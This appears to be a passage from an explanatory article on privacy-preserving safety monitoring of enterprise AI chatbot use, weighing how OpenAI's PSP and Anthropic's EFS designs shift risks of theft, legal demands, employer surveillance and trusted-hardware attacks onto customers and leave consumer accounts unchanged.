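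Recent research casts doubt on the first assumption. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets, including keys, from Intel's and AMD's TEEs by attaching less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory. With the stolen keys, an operator could pretend that a program was running in a sealed environment when it was not. The attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD treat such attacks as outside what their chips protect against. But the parties the user wants to keep out are the AI company and its cloud provider, and one of them has that access.

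The log also creates a safety problem, because the user can read every entry, so someone planning an attack would find out that the company had received a report about them. The designers could delay some entries, as courts sometimes delay telling a suspect about a wiretap, but users would then have to trust whoever decides on the delay.

### What the designs leave unresolved

When OpenAI explained how it would pace its model development, it cited PSP as proof that it can make safety and privacy "advance together". CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic's promise to customers that EFS gives them complete privacy, the same as zero retention. Both claims are partly right. If an AI company has no readable copy of a conversation, its employees cannot browse it and thieves cannot steal it from the company's servers. Police who want the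 conversation must go to the customer, who then knows about the demand and can fight it, whereas under the June rule they could have gone to Anthropic.

But the customer now has to keep records that zero retention did not require. Someone suing a bank could ask a judge for its stored conversations with Claude, and a thief who breaks into the bank's cloud account may find 30 days of them. Of the four dangers that EFF listed in 2025, the two that involve the AI company itself, selling data and using them for advertising, become much less likely. The other two, theft and legal demands, shift to the customer. Gogia argues that zero retention similarly shifts the work of investigating incidents to the customer.

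"Customer" also means the organisation that pays, rather than the employee who uses the system. Under EFS, a bank's security staff can read what a cashier asked Claude about a medical condition or a complaint against a manager. Employers could already record what their staff do on office computers, and many did, but the monitoring gives them a reason to keep a complete record, and its alerts show them where to look.

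Because the signal is limited, OpenAI's staff cannot tell whether an alert marked "cyberattack, severe" concerns a criminal or a company testing its own defences unless they see the content. They can cut the customer off and risk harming an innocent one, wait and risk letting a guilty one continue, or ask to see the records. A customer whose business has stopped is likely to agree, so the right to withhold content gives the least protection to customers under suspicion, who need it most. Similarly, when age-check software misjudges people, they end up sending in their passports. Gogia thinks the architecture is workable and that verification is the hard part.

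Customers also have to trust that the software does only what the company describes. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues that encryption and remote attestation of a machine's software give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists unresolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. An update could make a program that now reports only cyberattacks and biological weapons report political organising too, without changing where the data are stored or who holds the keys. Critics raised the same objection in 2021 to Apple's plan to scan photographs on users' phones.

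Even in an honest system, many alerts together may reveal more than any single one. Shiina and colleagues note that PSP limits each signal but that the total across many reviews remains an open issue. If an alert can take one of 32 values, it can carry five bits of information, so a thousand alerts could carry 5,000 bits, enough for about 100 words of ordinary text. A company would have to design its reviews deliberately to extract text this way, so the risk is mainly a reason for outsiders to check the software and count the alerts.

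People with different values will disagree about whether it matters that software reads a conversation no person will see. EDRi compares scanning messages to opening every letter, and the comparison does not depend on who opens them. Someone who accepts it will object to PSP and EFS even if neither ever makes a mistake. Others think the harm begins when a person reads the text or acts on it, so for them both systems are a large improvement. The comparison is weaker for chatbots, because their software must read every prompt anyway, though users send prompts to get answers, not to have the software judge whether they are dangerous.

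The published support for EFS comes from its customers. Wells Fargo's security chief, payment companies, software firms and a body that represents the largest American banks all praised it. They care about secrecy, their legal duties and control over their own data, and their approval is good evidence that EFS serves those interests. It doesn't show that a digital-rights organisation would approve, because such a group also asks about the cashier and about people who have no contract to negotiate.

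People with ordinary accounts have gained nothing from these systems so far. PSP and EFS are for organisations, while ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans and Claude's consumer plans keep conversations as they did before. The journalists, dissidents and frightened teenagers EFF worries about mostly use plans like these. Large businesses have more bargaining power than consumers. They got Anthropic to change a rule in 12 weeks, even though the rule only put them under terms that consumers already had.

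Extending the designs to consumers would be hard. Most people do not rent cloud storage, and a lone attacker who controlled the records would delete them, whereas a bank has agreed by contract to keep its records for 30 days. So the company would have to store consumers' records in a form it could not read, as CORDE does with saved conversations. It would then be unable to read threats like those that led OpenAI to alert the FBI in the Florida case. A consumer version would need a rule for such emergencies that says what the software may disclose, to whom, and when the user finds out.
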